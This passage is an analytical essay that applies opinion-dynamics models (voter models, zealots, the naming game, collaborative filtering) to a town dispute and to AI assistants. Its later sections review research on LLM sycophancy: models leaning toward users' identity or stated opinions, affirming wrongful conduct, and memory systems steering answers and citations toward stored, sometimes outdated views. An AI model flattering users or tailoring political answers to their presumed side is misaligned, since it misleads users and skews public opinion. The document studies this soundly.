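(1 − 1/q)^F

This group is 33% of people when there are five features with five possible traits each, and 59% when each feature has ten. The group never changes if people interact only with the medium, but contact with neighbours shrinks it.

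The same paper also shows that the resulting diversity can be modest. In every run, the largest cultural domain was the medium's own, and it was larger than all the others combined. The others averaged about three people each. González-Avella and colleagues measure diversity by counting domains, so a population with one huge majority and many tiny domains counts as very diverse.

The effect of a medium also depends on population size. Earlier work had found that, with five features and five traits, a medium begins to break up a single culture at a strength of about 0.03. Peres and Fontanari (2009), in *Mass media destabilizes the cultural homogeneous regime in Axelrod's model*, simulated grids of up to 3,000 by 3,000 and concluded that this threshold was an artefact of small grids. At a strength of 0.01, grids of up to 600 by 600 seemed to be heading for a single culture, but those larger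 than 1,000 by 1,000 kept separate domains. In an infinite population, any strength above zero would prevent complete uniformity. At 0.01, though, their fitted curve gives only about one domain per two million people, so in practice such a population has a single culture.

Axelrod's model is an exception to the rule that a common signal produces agreement, but only because people in the model ignore anything completely unlike them. The town would behave this way only if some residents dismissed the majority view outright and their neighbours rarely gave them a reason to reconsider.

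### Sources that never change

The majority source starts neutral and settles on whichever side gets ahead. Other sources are committed from the start, such as a newspaper with a fixed editorial position or a campaigner nobody can persuade. In this literature, an agent who influences others but never changes opinion is called a zealot. In a voter model, a medium of weight λ with a fixed message has the same effect as making a share λ of the population zealots, so dm/dt = λ(M − m) still applies, with M now constant.

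So if all the zealots are on one side, everyone else eventually adopts their view, even if they all start out against it. Kitching and colleagues state that in the standard voter model any fraction of zealots above zero is enough, even in an infinite population. If 5% of a million people are zealots for closure and all the others oppose it, the last opponent switches after about 275 updates per person.

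A zealot who eventually wins may still take very long to do so. In a large, evenly split town, a lone zealot needs about 1.06N updates per person on average, by a standard approximation for large N. Without the zealot, the town would reach agreement in about 0.69N. The zealot takes longer because about half the time the town first moves close to unanimity on the other side, and the zealot then has to win it back.

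Zealots on both sides make permanent consensus impossible. Mobilia, Petersen and Redner (2007), in *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model*, derived the long-run average of m for Z₊ zealots on one side and Z₋ on the other:

m* = (Z₊ − Z₋) / (Z₊ + Z₋)

This average depends only on the ratio between the two groups. With 120 zealots for closure and 60 against, two thirds of the town supports closure on average, whether the town has a thousand people or a million. The number of zealots determines how widely m varies around the average. With Z zealots on each side, the typical deviation is proportional to 1/√Z, again regardless of population size. With fifty on each side, support for closure in a town of a million would stay between 45% and 55% about two thirds of the time.

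Mobilia and colleagues conclude that "just a few zealots" can prevent even a robust majority from forming, but this describes the long run. Under their rate equation, a hundred zealots in a population of a million need about 10,000 updates per person to bring the population to its balance point. At one update a week, that takes more than 190 years.

Khalil, San Miguel and Toral (2018), in *Zealots in the mean-field noisy voter model*, showed that adding equal numbers of zealots on each side is mathematically equivalent to adding noise, in the form of private coin tosses. One opposing pair among N other people corresponds to a noise level of 2/(N + 2). This is the changeover level, at which every value of m is equally likely, so one pair is enough to end the long spells near unanimity.

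As with noise, residents who aren't zealots have no lasting preference. A stable 50–50 division could therefore come either from zealots balanced between the two sides or from a source that repeats people's own histories.

### Where the 10% figure comes from

The often-quoted claim that a committed minority needs about 10% of the population comes from a different model than the result that any fraction of zealots suffices. *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) derived the 10% figure from a two-opinion version of the naming game, a model of how groups settle on a shared word.

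In the naming game, a person can hold opinion A, opinion B or both. At each step, a random speaker voices one of her opinions. If the listener already holds it, both keep only that opinion. Otherwise, the listener adds it to her own. Xie and colleagues started with a committed minority holding A and everyone else holding B. When the minority is below a critical fraction of 9.8%, the time until everyone adopts A grows exponentially with population size N, so in a large population it practically never happens. Above the critical fraction, the time grows only as ln N. Just below the critical fraction, about 65% of the population still holds only B, and just above it that share drops to zero.

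The threshold exists because converting a person takes more than one conversation. Someone at B who hears A holds both opinions for a while, and she drops B only if a later exchange settles on A before one settles on B. When A is rare, most people who hold both return to B. In the voter model, a single encounter converts a person completely, so switches in the two directions balance and even a tiny constant push toward one opinion adds up.

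The threshold depends on the details of the naming game. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015) puts it at about 7% if only the listener updates after each conversation. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), a primer on such models, gives a range of 10% to 40% when people differ in how committed they are. In one simulation in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021), where people also talked in groups and did not always accept what the group had agreed on, a single committed person converted a network of 327. Empirical and model-based estimates together range from 3.5% to 40%, according to *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024). Given this range, the 10% figure is better read as a property of one persuasion rule than as a fact about societies.

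In voter models, committed agents also face a threshold when the opposing side has an advantage. *Commitment versus persuasion in the three-party constrained voter model* (Mobilia, 2012) studies committed centrists and two radical camps whose members are more persuasive than centrists. If the more persuasive of the two camps has an advantage of δ over centrists, centrism prevails only when committed centrists make up at least δ/(1 + δ) of the population. That share is about 9% for an advantage of 10% and a third for an advantage of 50%.

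Kitching and colleagues also studied a "partisan" voter model, in which half the susceptible people have a permanent preference for each opinion and switch more readily towards it. With ε for the strength of the preference, the fraction of one-sided zealots needed for consensus is

z_c = 2ε² / (1 + ε²)

This is about 8% for ε = 0.2 and 40% for ε = 0.5. The partisan model is the closest of these to a town where a source that repeats personal histories has already produced two camps, because people in both have lasting leanings that a common signal must overcome. In the partisan model these leanings never change, whereas in the town a large enough majority can eventually reverse a person's record.

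When the exponent q is below 1, minorities have more than proportional influence, and no fraction of zealots guarantees consensus because the last few dissenters can always win people back. Latané's exponents fall in this range, so even the simplest result about zealots depends on people responding to a group in proportion to its size.

### Pooling the histories of similar users

Collaborative filtering lies between a source that uses one person's history and a source that uses everybody's. Bellina and colleagues (2023) model it with two adjustable strengths. Write r_vi for the number of times that user v has chosen item i, and s_uv for the similarity between the histories of users u and v, which is 1 if they have chosen the same items in the same proportions and close to 0 if they have almost nothing in common. The probability that user u now chooses item i is

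Σ_v [ s_uv^α / Σ_w s_uw^α ] × [ r_vi^β / Σ_j r_vj^β ]

In effect, the user first picks a user (possibly herself), favouring those similar to her, and then picks an item from that user's history, favouring the ones chosen most often. The similarity bias α sets how strongly she favours similar users, and the popularity bias β sets how strongly she favours items that user chose often.

At extreme parameter values, the formula reduces to sources already described. When α = 0, all users draw on the same pool of histories. If β is also very large, each user contributes only her favourite item to the pool, so the globally most popular item gains ground until the system reaches consensus. When α and β are both very large, each user draws only on her own history and always repeats her first random choice, which gives the polarised phase. When β = 0, history has no influence and all choices are random,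 which gives the disordered phase.

The boundary of the disordered phase lies at β = 1, whatever the value of α. If a user has by chance chosen one item slightly more often than the rest, that excess grows at a rate proportional to β − 1, so it shrinks when β is below 1. The voter model's boundary lies at proportional copying for the same reason, since leads grow when a source exaggerates them and disappear when it understates them. The textbook formula for collaborative filtering has α = β = 1, which puts it on the boundary.

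Above β = 1, whether users reach consensus or polarise depends on similarity. In simulations with 40 users, 40 items and β = 5, everyone settled on the same item at α = 0.5, while at α = 5 the users split into groups. Members of different groups then have nothing in common and no longer influence each other, much as in Axelrod's model.

Users in this model respond only to recommendations and never talk to each other. In the town, neighbours also copy one another, which would keep bringing the groups' opinions closer, so a similarity bias strong enough to divide isolated users might not divide the residents.

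Simulations based on real data point to weaker effects that vary by system. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) ran several recommenders in a feedback loop on data from Amazon and Last.fm, and measured how similar users became as they adopted more of the recommendations. On the Last.fm data, average similarity rose by at most about 15% between no adoption and full adoption, and one recommender lowered it slightly. On the Amazon data, the recommenders that concentrated demand on a few items also made users more similar.

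However, average similarity cannot distinguish consensus from polarisation. If people with scattered tastes split into two groups, each devoted to a different item, average similarity rises because about half of all pairs now match perfectly.

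## Assistants that agree with the view a user has just stated

An assistant can agree with its users without any record of their past opinions. If a resident types that she supports closing the street, it can tell her that closure is a good idea. Most tests of sycophancy measure this kind of agreement by putting an opinion in the prompt and checking whether the answer leans towards it. Many models' answers do, some strongly. In the voter model, though, a source that agrees with people's current opinions doesn't create lasting camps.

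### Copying one's own present opinion

Suppose the source always gives a person the opinion she holds at that moment. With probability λ she copies it, and nothing changes. With probability 1 − λ she copies another resident, as in the plain voter model. The chance that m rises is therefore

P(m rises) = (1 − λ) × (N₋ / N) × N₊ / (N − 1)

and the chance that it falls is the same. The drift is still zero, and a side that starts with 60% of the town still wins in 60% of runs. The source only wastes a share λ of all updates, so everything takes 1/(1 − λ) times as long. A thousand residents who start evenly divided need about 693 updates each to reach consensus without the source, 866 at λ = 0.2 and 6,930 at λ = 0.9.

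A source that repeats people's present opinions has no critical group size. At λ = 0.5, it only doubles the time to consensus, whereas a source that repeats people's past majority opinions can keep a group of a few dozen divided. Repeating present opinions is mathematically equivalent to giving all voters the same fixed reluctance to switch, a case that Stark, Tessone and Schweitzer studied.

Over short periods, a source that repeats users' present opinions is easy to confuse with one that repeats past majorities. Suppose residents of a large, evenly split town with λ = 0.2 are asked for their opinion twice. If the source repeats present opinions, 60% of people who have reconsidered once in between give the same answer both times. The figure falls to 52% after two updates and 50.4% after three, because the correlation between the two answers is λᵏ after k updates. If the source repeats past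 majorities, and the records have had time to form, the figure is 52% however long the gap. An agreeable assistant can therefore make people's opinions look more stable from one week to the next without giving them a lasting preference for either side.

Uneven use matters more. A resident who often consults an agreeable assistant switches less often than her neighbours, so they have more chances to copy her than she has to copy them. Each resident's view therefore has weight 1/(1 − λ) in calculating which side wins, using her own λ. Suppose 100 residents with λ = 0.9 all favour closure, and 900 who never use an assistant all oppose it. Each heavy user counts as ten people, so closure wins with probability 1,000/1,900, or 53%, instead of the 10% it would have if everyone counted equally. Someone with λ = 1 listens only to an assistant that agrees with her, so she never changes her mind and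 is in effect a zealot.

Apart from that extreme case, the threshold comes back only if the assistant keeps agreeing with the user's old view for a while after she changes her mind. A test within one conversation can't detect this, because the prompt gives the model only one opinion and the simulated user never changes hers. Tests on factual questions have the same limitation. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) describes SycEval, in which researchers disputed the answers that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave to questions in mathematics and medicine. They classed 58% of the interactions as sycophantic, including those where the model gave way to a user who was right. The models are now old, but tests of this design are still common.

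### Thirteen models and 450 dilemmas

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* measures in detail how far models move on political questions. GPT-4.1 wrote the 450 policy dilemmas, fifteen on each of thirty subjects from the minimum wage to nuclear policy, and paired each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning response. American crowd workers agreed with its labels for the responses in 93.5% of cases. GPT-4.1 then turned each dilemma into a short news item with evidence for both sides. In one, a city raises its minimum wage, low-wage workers' hourly earnings rise 20%, and 12% of small businesses report moving to cheaper areas nearby.

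The model under test had to give an opinion on the news item in no more than 200 words. In the baseline condition, it saw only the item. In the other three conditions, it also saw an identity label, a stated opinion, or both. The label was a paragraph about one of nine groups in the Pew Research Center's 2021 typology of the American public, such as Committed Conservatives or the Outsider Left. The opinion was a first-person passage arguing for one side, with no clues to the speaker's identity when it appeared without a label. Three language models scored every answer from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right). A model's shift is its score in one of the other three conditions minus its baseline score.

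A label alone moved all 13 models towards the position they associated with the group. Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-4.7 moved furthest, by up to 9.0 points to the right for right-leaning groups and 7.0 points to the left for left-leaning ones. With identity labels, the gap between a model's rightward and leftward shifts was 15.8 points for Kimi-K2.5 and 14.4 for GLM-4.7, compared with 4.6 for Llama-3.3-70B and 4.0 for Mistral-Small-3.2-24B.

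The order of the models nearly reverses when users state their opinions. Llama had the largest gap, at 10.3 points, or about half the scale. Mistral's gap was 8.3, and Qwen3-32B's was only 1.1. Kimi-K2.5 was the only model that moved against its users' opinions, with a gap of −5.2. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between susceptibility to identity and susceptibility to stated opinions was −0.76. A test that used only stated opinions would therefore make Kimi-K2.5 look resistant to its users, although it had one of the strongest responses to their identity. Thirteen models is a small sample for a correlation, and the paper urges caution about the exact ranking.

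The label and the opinion together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects. Depending on the model, the average shift with both was 3.8 to 7.1 points, compared with 6.6 to 10.5 if the separate shifts were added. The combined shift was usually close to the larger of the two separate shifts. Some shortfall is inevitable when the label and opinion point in opposite directions, because they partly cancel, but the combined shift was also smaller than the sum when they agreed, averaging 5.4 to 6.4 points.

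The judges also recorded how an answer favoured one side. Pooled over all models, the rates for two of the faults were:

| What the model saw besides the news item | Treated one side as the only defensible one | Left out one side's facts or arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% | 9% |
| Identity label | 30% | 20% |
| Stated opinion | 38% | 28% |
| Both | 49% | 39% |

Labels shifted the stance scores a lot but produced fewer of these obvious faults than opinions did. A user who has given no opinion may therefore have trouble noticing that the answer leans towards her group.

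Giving the assistant a political persona of its own, such as a centrist one, did little to prevent this in a test of five models. The persona changed a model's starting position but explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far users moved it.

The point scores are better for comparing models than for judging how partisan an answer is. In one example, a news item reported that investment in renewable energy and manufacturers' compliance costs both rose after a region tightened its air-quality rules, and a conservative user complained about the costs. Llama replied that the rules were well-intentioned, emphasized the burden on small businesses and families, and proposed a more balanced approach with support for them. The judges scored this answer +8.5, in the band for answers that explicitly put right-leaning values first, but many readers would probably call it mildly conservative. Human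 raters' scores for 100 answers correlated with the judges' scores at 0.63, but a correlation can't show whether the judges' scores are too extreme.

A model can also shift toward a user's view without repeating it. If its baseline is −4, a shift of 4 points to the right produces a neutral answer, which gives a right-leaning user no opinion to copy. The instructions also asked for an opinion outright, which ordinary users often don't do. However, each test was a single exchange, and the paper suggests that models may shift further toward the user's view over a long conversation.

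### Labels that outlast opinions

For the town, the result about identity may matter more than the one about opinions. An opinion in the prompt changes when the resident changes her mind, while a label such as "Committed Conservative" usually stays the same. Suppose the source gives each resident a fixed signal s, either +1 or −1, according to her political group. Her average opinion in the long run is then

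x = (1 − λ)m + λs

and averaging this over the whole town shows that m settles around the average signal. If 60% of residents belong to a group whose signal is −1 and λ = 0.1, m settles around −0.2. Members of that group oppose closure 64% of the time and everyone else opposes it 54% of the time.

The ten-point difference persists however large the town is. A source that relies on labels has its signals from the start, and a majority can't weaken them the way it can weaken the records an own-history source uses. Small groups may still come close to unanimity for a while, as in the noisy voter model, but they can't stay there. Identity-matching could therefore divide groups far below the critical size for an own-history source.

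A few results in the study come close to this case. When a user with the Committed Conservatives label argued for a left-leaning position, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B both moved to the right, by 6.9 and 6.8 points. Such an assistant would repeat her group's usual view to a resident who had abandoned it. These results were exceptions. When given both the user's group and stated opinion, nearly every model moved its average answer towards the stated opinion. The researchers also supplied a full description of the user's group, which a deployed assistant would have to infer or retrieve from memory. Many local disputes, including the one about the street, may have no party line for a model to infer.

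### Approval of what people have done

Models also agree with users about their private lives. Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared 11 models with human respondents in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the user described deception or illegal acts. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single interaction with a sycophantic model made people more convinced they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict.

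In one test reported in an earlier version of the paper, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), models responded to 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged that all 2,000 posters had, but the models told them on average in 51% of cases that they were not at fault. In a live experiment, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to make amends.

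These findings concern personal conduct, so they are only indirect evidence about political stance. Each participant in the experiment brought a different quarrel, so there was no shared question on which opinions could converge or divide. A model can also affirm a person while disagreeing with the opinion she has just stated. For example, if a resident writes that she was wrong to shout at a neighbour, a reply that she did nothing wrong is sycophantic in Cheng and colleagues' sense. The 49% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often assistants repeat people's political opinions.

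### How training on approval favours agreement

Developers commonly train chat assistants on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which they will prefer, and the developer adjusts the assistant so its answers score higher. If people like agreement, the reward model learns to score it highly. In both experiments in the earlier version of their paper, Cheng and colleagues found that participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality. Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

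Even a slight preference can have a large effect. Suppose that when two answers are otherwise equally good, raters pick the agreeing one 55% of the time. A standard reward model then scores it higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Developers usually add a penalty of strength β for moving far from the model's original behaviour. In theory, training then multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by

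e^(0.2/β)

With β = 0.1 this is about 7.4, so an assistant that used to agree half the time would agree 88% of the time.

These numbers are only an illustration. Cheng and colleagues argue that user feedback can amplify sycophancy, but they did not train a model to measure this effect. Developers can also reward accuracy or balance, which would counter it.

Ratings of this kind should mostly favour agreement with the user's current view. A resident who has changed her mind about the street would probably be annoyed by an answer that assumed her old view, and would rate it lower. If so, training on approval encourages the kind of agreement that only slows consensus in the voter model, and discourages the outdated answers that an own-history source would give. An assistant would be more likely to give outdated answers by mistake, because its memory holds her old opinion and nothing newer.

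### What developers aim for

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI announced the latest version on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model should approach questions objectively by default. Users and developers can explicitly ask it to take a particular perspective, but it shouldn't assume they want one just because it thinks they would like to hear it.

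The Spec also warns that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails to use its abilities where people most need them, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The same passage warns against the opposite mistake of privately deciding what someone "really" wants and acting on that. Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so the October revision probably did not sharply change its aims.

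Under these rules, a supporter and an opponent of a street closure who both ask what happened to shops on other closed streets should get the same answer. A supporter who asks for the best case for closure can have it. In the voter model, that request produces a present-opinion source, which does not prevent eventual consensus. But if a user asks the assistant to answer every question from a conservative point of view, it would keep doing so after her opinion on a particular issue had changed. The request would then act like the fixed identity signal, even though she had chosen it herself.

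The new Spec also has a section on context, under which the model should use earlier conversations and memories to understand a user's intentions and preferences. It may be hard to do this without also guessing which side the user is on. If a resident asks how the closure would affect her, it is relevant that she cycles to work, but this is also a good clue to the answer she would like.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* reports that the company's own measurements found about 30% less political bias in GPT-5, a 2025 model, than in earlier models, and signs of bias in less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses. The second figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of those responses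 were about politics. If one in a thousand were, up to 10% of the political ones could have shown signs of bias.

Iyer describes experiments by Rathje and colleagues in which GPT-4o made people's political attitudes more extreme when it was instructed to validate them, but had no significant effect on extremity without that instruction.

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* includes tests of three models from 2026 that were not instructed to agree with the user. On economic questions with no information about the user, IBM's Granite-4.1-8B treated one side as the only defensible one in 2% of answers, Google's Gemma-4-31B in 16% and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.5 in 26%. When the models were given a label for the user's identity, the rates rose to 12%, 63% and 59%. Gemma was more even-handed than Kimi only without the label, so a neutrality test that omits information about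 the user can miss most of a model's one-sided answers.

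## Assistants that remember a user's earlier views

If a resident has changed her mind about the street since March, an assistant that remembers her old view could pull her back towards it, as the own-history source does. This depends on what the assistant stored in March, whether anything has replaced it since, and what she says when she asks again.

### What assistants keep

OpenAI's June 2026 post *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's memory has changed a good deal since its launch in April 2024. It began as a list of "saved memories", which ChatGPT added to during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember something. OpenAI said in a statement quoted by the technology site Thurrott that users had to keep the list up to date themselves and that entries could contradict one another.

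In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that goes through past chats and writes up what seems useful. The 2026 version relies on this process much more. It keeps revising a summary of the user and is meant to update it as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes a note about a past trip after July. OpenAI's score for long-term accuracy rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*.

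The old list still exists, and some users can switch back to it, so an opinion from March can remain stored in several places. OpenAI explains on its help page that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it. The option "Don't mention this again" does not delete the original source.

Memories of opinions are also harder to update than memories of travel plans. A trip ends on a known date, but if the resident's neighbours talk her out of supporting the closure, her chats won't show the change unless she mentions it.

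OpenAI's help page does not exclude political views from memory, and it warns that sensitive information can appear there if a user shares it. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) tested whether ChatGPT would store such views. Using new accounts, they posed as two people, one with typically Republican and one with typically Democratic opinions on abortion, guns, diversity programmes and vaccination. Repeating the opinions up to ten times left nothing in memory, but discussing them worked better. ChatGPT saved support for legal abortion after eight messages, then support for diversity programmes and gun control after one message each. It had not saved opposition to diversity programmes after twenty messages or concern about vaccines after ten, and did so only when the researchers explicitly told it to remember them. Dreaming does not depend on such requests,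 so political views probably enter memory more easily now.

According to *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Claude and Gemini also carry memories from one conversation to the next, and leaked system prompts suggest that they and ChatGPT usually give the model a set of remembered statements at the start of a conversation. Gemini can also use a person's web search history, and Meta's assistant can use their Facebook and Instagram activity, according to *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026).

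### When the user says nothing about her present view

Most tests of memory put an old opinion in the model's context and then ask a neutral question. Although no one in these tests changes their mind, the results also apply to users who have changed theirs without telling the assistant, because the model receives the same input.

Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models between four and sixteen remembered statements about a user, followed by a question that called for an objective answer. Two hundred of their samples tested sycophancy, 40 of them with ideological beliefs. Another model scored how much the memories had distorted each answer. The median model failed on 97.8% of the samples and the best, GPT-5.2, on 59%. The average failure rate on the ideological samples was 92.8%. Models failed substantially less often without the memories.

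These rates are much higher than ordinary users should expect. The researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and they counted a sample as failed if any of three answers was bad. If the failures were spread evenly over the samples, GPT-5.2's 59% could mean that as few as 26% of its individual answers were bad. The corresponding figure for the median model is 72%, which is still high.

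When Pulipaka and colleagues filtered the memories, passing on only those that closely resembled the question, the average sycophancy failure rate fell from 88% to 14%. But the rate at which models failed to use helpful memories, such as a stated preference, rose from 20% to 97%.

A stored memory can also influence an assistant more than the full conversation it came from. In *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user defended a mistaken view, and the model later answered a question on the same subject. Bensal and colleagues measured how often the model switched to the user's wrong answer after giving the right one without any history. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it was given the whole earlier conversation. The rate rose to 41.2% when Mem0, a commercial memory system, reduced the conversation to a few notes, and was 18.1%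 and 34.3% with two other memory systems. Bensal and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the notes, which keep the user's claim and omit whatever corrected it. With Mem0, the rate was almost the same whether the assistant had originally objected to the claim or supported it.

The rates for GPT-5.2 stayed below 4% on science and medicine with every memory system. A dispute about a street is probably closer to the moral questions, since there is no textbook answer to weigh against the remembered view.

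An assistant can favour a remembered view without stating it, by choosing which sources to cite. Hagar (2026, *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*) asked six models about the 2026 US midterm elections in 3,000 trials, keeping the search results fixed and changing only a short memory about the user. A memory that the user preferred a particular publisher raised that publisher's chance of being among the first three citations by 33 to 39 percentage points. Memories that the user was a Republican or distrusted mainstream media shifted citations politically to the right, and the distrust memory also increased citations of sources with misinformation or conspiracy claims by 6.3 points. If the user had since left the party, the Republican memory would keep shifting citations until something replaced it.

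An assistant may infer a user's political identity even if she never names a party. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that models took four statements by a user as evidence of her political identity beyond the question under discussion. An assistant that stores such an inference has something close to the fixed identity label.

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu's experiment is the only one of these on a real ChatGPT account, but it is small. They compared each persona's answers to eight questions. Asked how to improve America, ChatGPT with the Republican memories suggested teaching national history and supporting local businesses. With the Democratic memories, it suggested more money for public schools and stronger diversity programmes. The answers hardly differed on news, science and the effects of climate change. The researchers also measured the share of distinct words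 that two answers had in common. It averaged 0.24 between the two personas' answers, but it was no higher (0.23) between answers to the same Republican persona when her views came from memory and when they came from custom instructions, a box where users describe themselves. The evidence of political tailoring therefore rests on the researchers' reading of the answers. They mostly had only one answer per question and condition, so some of the differences may be chance.

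### Flattery and perspective are different things

Jain and colleagues used real conversations from 38 American college students, who each sent an average of 90 everyday queries to a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini over two weeks. They then gave several models either these conversations or a short memory profile distilled from them. They looked for agreement sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user excessively, and perspective sycophancy, in which it adopts the user's point of view.

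The test of agreement had the models respond to ten personal dilemmas in which a Reddit forum had judged that the person asking behaved badly. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest any wrongdoing.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with the user's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
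| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

The two exceptions show that memory does not always make a model more flattering, though Jain and colleagues point out that Llama may simply have written poor profiles. When flattery does increase, knowledge of the user is not always the cause. Llama's rate rose by 15 points, and Gemini's by 9, when the researchers filled the context with conversations unrelated to the user.

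Perspective is the kind that matters for the town. To test it, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each explained policies on topics such as immigration and taxes, with and without access to a student's conversations. The student then rated on a four-point scale how closely each explanation matched her views. On average, the conversations made no significant difference. The match improved only when the model could infer the student's politics. If she rated its guess very accurate, the improvement was a quarter to half a point. Claude's guesses were at least somewhat accurate for 45% of the students and GPT-4.1 Mini's for 71%. The researchers did not test memory profiles on this task, though these had produced the largest increases in flattery.

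The students compared the explanations with their views at the time of the survey. If a student had changed her mind during the two weeks, an explanation that matched her old view would have lowered the score. High perspective sycophancy in this study is therefore evidence that the explanations agreed with the students' current views, and it can't show a pull towards earlier ones.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation, even though it compares matching and mismatching profiles. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages in which an invented person makes a claim that deserves some challenge, and measured how often 14 models failed to challenge it. Adding a one-paragraph profile of that person just before the message raised this rate by an average of 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o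 Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The extra effect of the matching profile fell to about 4 points when a long technical conversation separated it from the message, and to about 2 when the conversation was the person's own.

"Matched" means that the profile belongs to the person making the claim, so the stored information and the new message generally agree. A mismatched profile describes a different person, who may have no opinion on the subject, so it is a poor stand-in for the user's own earlier views. Still, if stored information readily overrode what users say, some mismatched profiles should have made the models agree less, and the average shows little sign of this.

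### When the old view and the new one conflict

If a resident does tell the assistant that she has changed her mind, it has two opinions from her and has to pick one. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. In one of its five tasks, a simulated user states a preference, later revises or reverses it, and then asks for something that depends on it. The task measures how often the answer follows the outdated preference.

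DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the outdated preference in 16% of cases when it had the entire dialogue in its context, and in 22% to 49% when one of seven memory systems replaced the dialogue. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, did so in 56% of cases with the dialogue and in 51% to 70% with the memory systems.

Some errors came from failing to retrieve the user's new preference, and others from failing to use it. The memory system LightMem retrieved only the old preference in 71% of Qwen's cases. Another system, A-Mem, retrieved both preferences in 99% of cases, but Qwen still answered correctly only 24% of the time. Asking DeepSeek "Are you sure?" as a follow-up made its performance on this task worse.

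So an assistant can be pulled towards a view its user has abandoned, even after the user has announced the change. But the tests used invented users, preferences instead of political opinions, and research systems instead of ChatGPT or Claude. The better model, when given the full dialogue, also followed the current preference in 78% of cases.

Bensal and colleagues found that assistants were much less sycophantic when the user took back what she had said. On the moral questions, sycophancy with Mem0 fell from 42.1% for a user who stood by her mistake to 6.9% for one who accepted the correction, and another system showed a similar drop. But the user retracted the mistake in the same conversation, before the system had written its notes, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to a note saved long before the retraction.

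Some users of commercial products complain that the chatbot keeps relying on an outdated description. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) reports interviews with people who use AI companions. One had moved a role-play forward two years, during which her character's grades had improved, but the companion went back to treating the character as a poor student. Another said, "Even when I express myself openly, he still thinks I am very guarded." These interviews show that the problem occurs but not how often, and none of the examples is about politics.

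No published study appears to have tested the exact case in the model, in which a deployed assistant stores a user's political opinion, the user changes her mind, and researchers check which opinion the assistant repeats. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a study could be run. In this trial, 992 people talked with a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Some used a version that received summaries of their earlier sessions, and others used one that started afresh each time. Several changes in how people saw the chatbot came mainly from repeated use, not personalisation. A political version would therefore need the same control group, and an event between sessions that led participants to change their minds.

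### How much history lasting camps need

The length of the memory matters as much as its accuracy. De Marzo and colleagues' source counts a person's entire past. Their paper does not cover a source that repeats the majority of her last W updates, but a rough version of their argument extends to that case.

The splitting time came from comparing the source's steady pull with the noise of chance encounters. In a large, evenly split town, the pull on a record of W updates is about λW and the noise about √W, so a resident's lean lasts only if

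λW > √W, or W > 1/λ²

by a clear margin. At λ = 0.05 and W = 400, pull and noise are both 20, and her recent record would point the wrong way about 16% of the time. If the pull is to be three times the noise, so that this happens only about once in 700 times, W has to be nine times as long.

| Source weight λ | W where pull equals noise | W where pull is three times the noise | The longer memory in years, at one update a week |
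|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 400 | 3,600 | 69 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 900 | 17 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 225 | 4.3 |
| 0.3 | 11 | 100 | 1.9 |

Even these camps would not be permanent. Old updates drop out of the record, which limits how hard it is to reverse, so a long enough run of contrary encounters eventually reverses it. This happens more easily in the smaller camp, whose members meet more people from the other side, so the larger camp gradually gains members. The time this takes increases roughly exponentially with λ²W.

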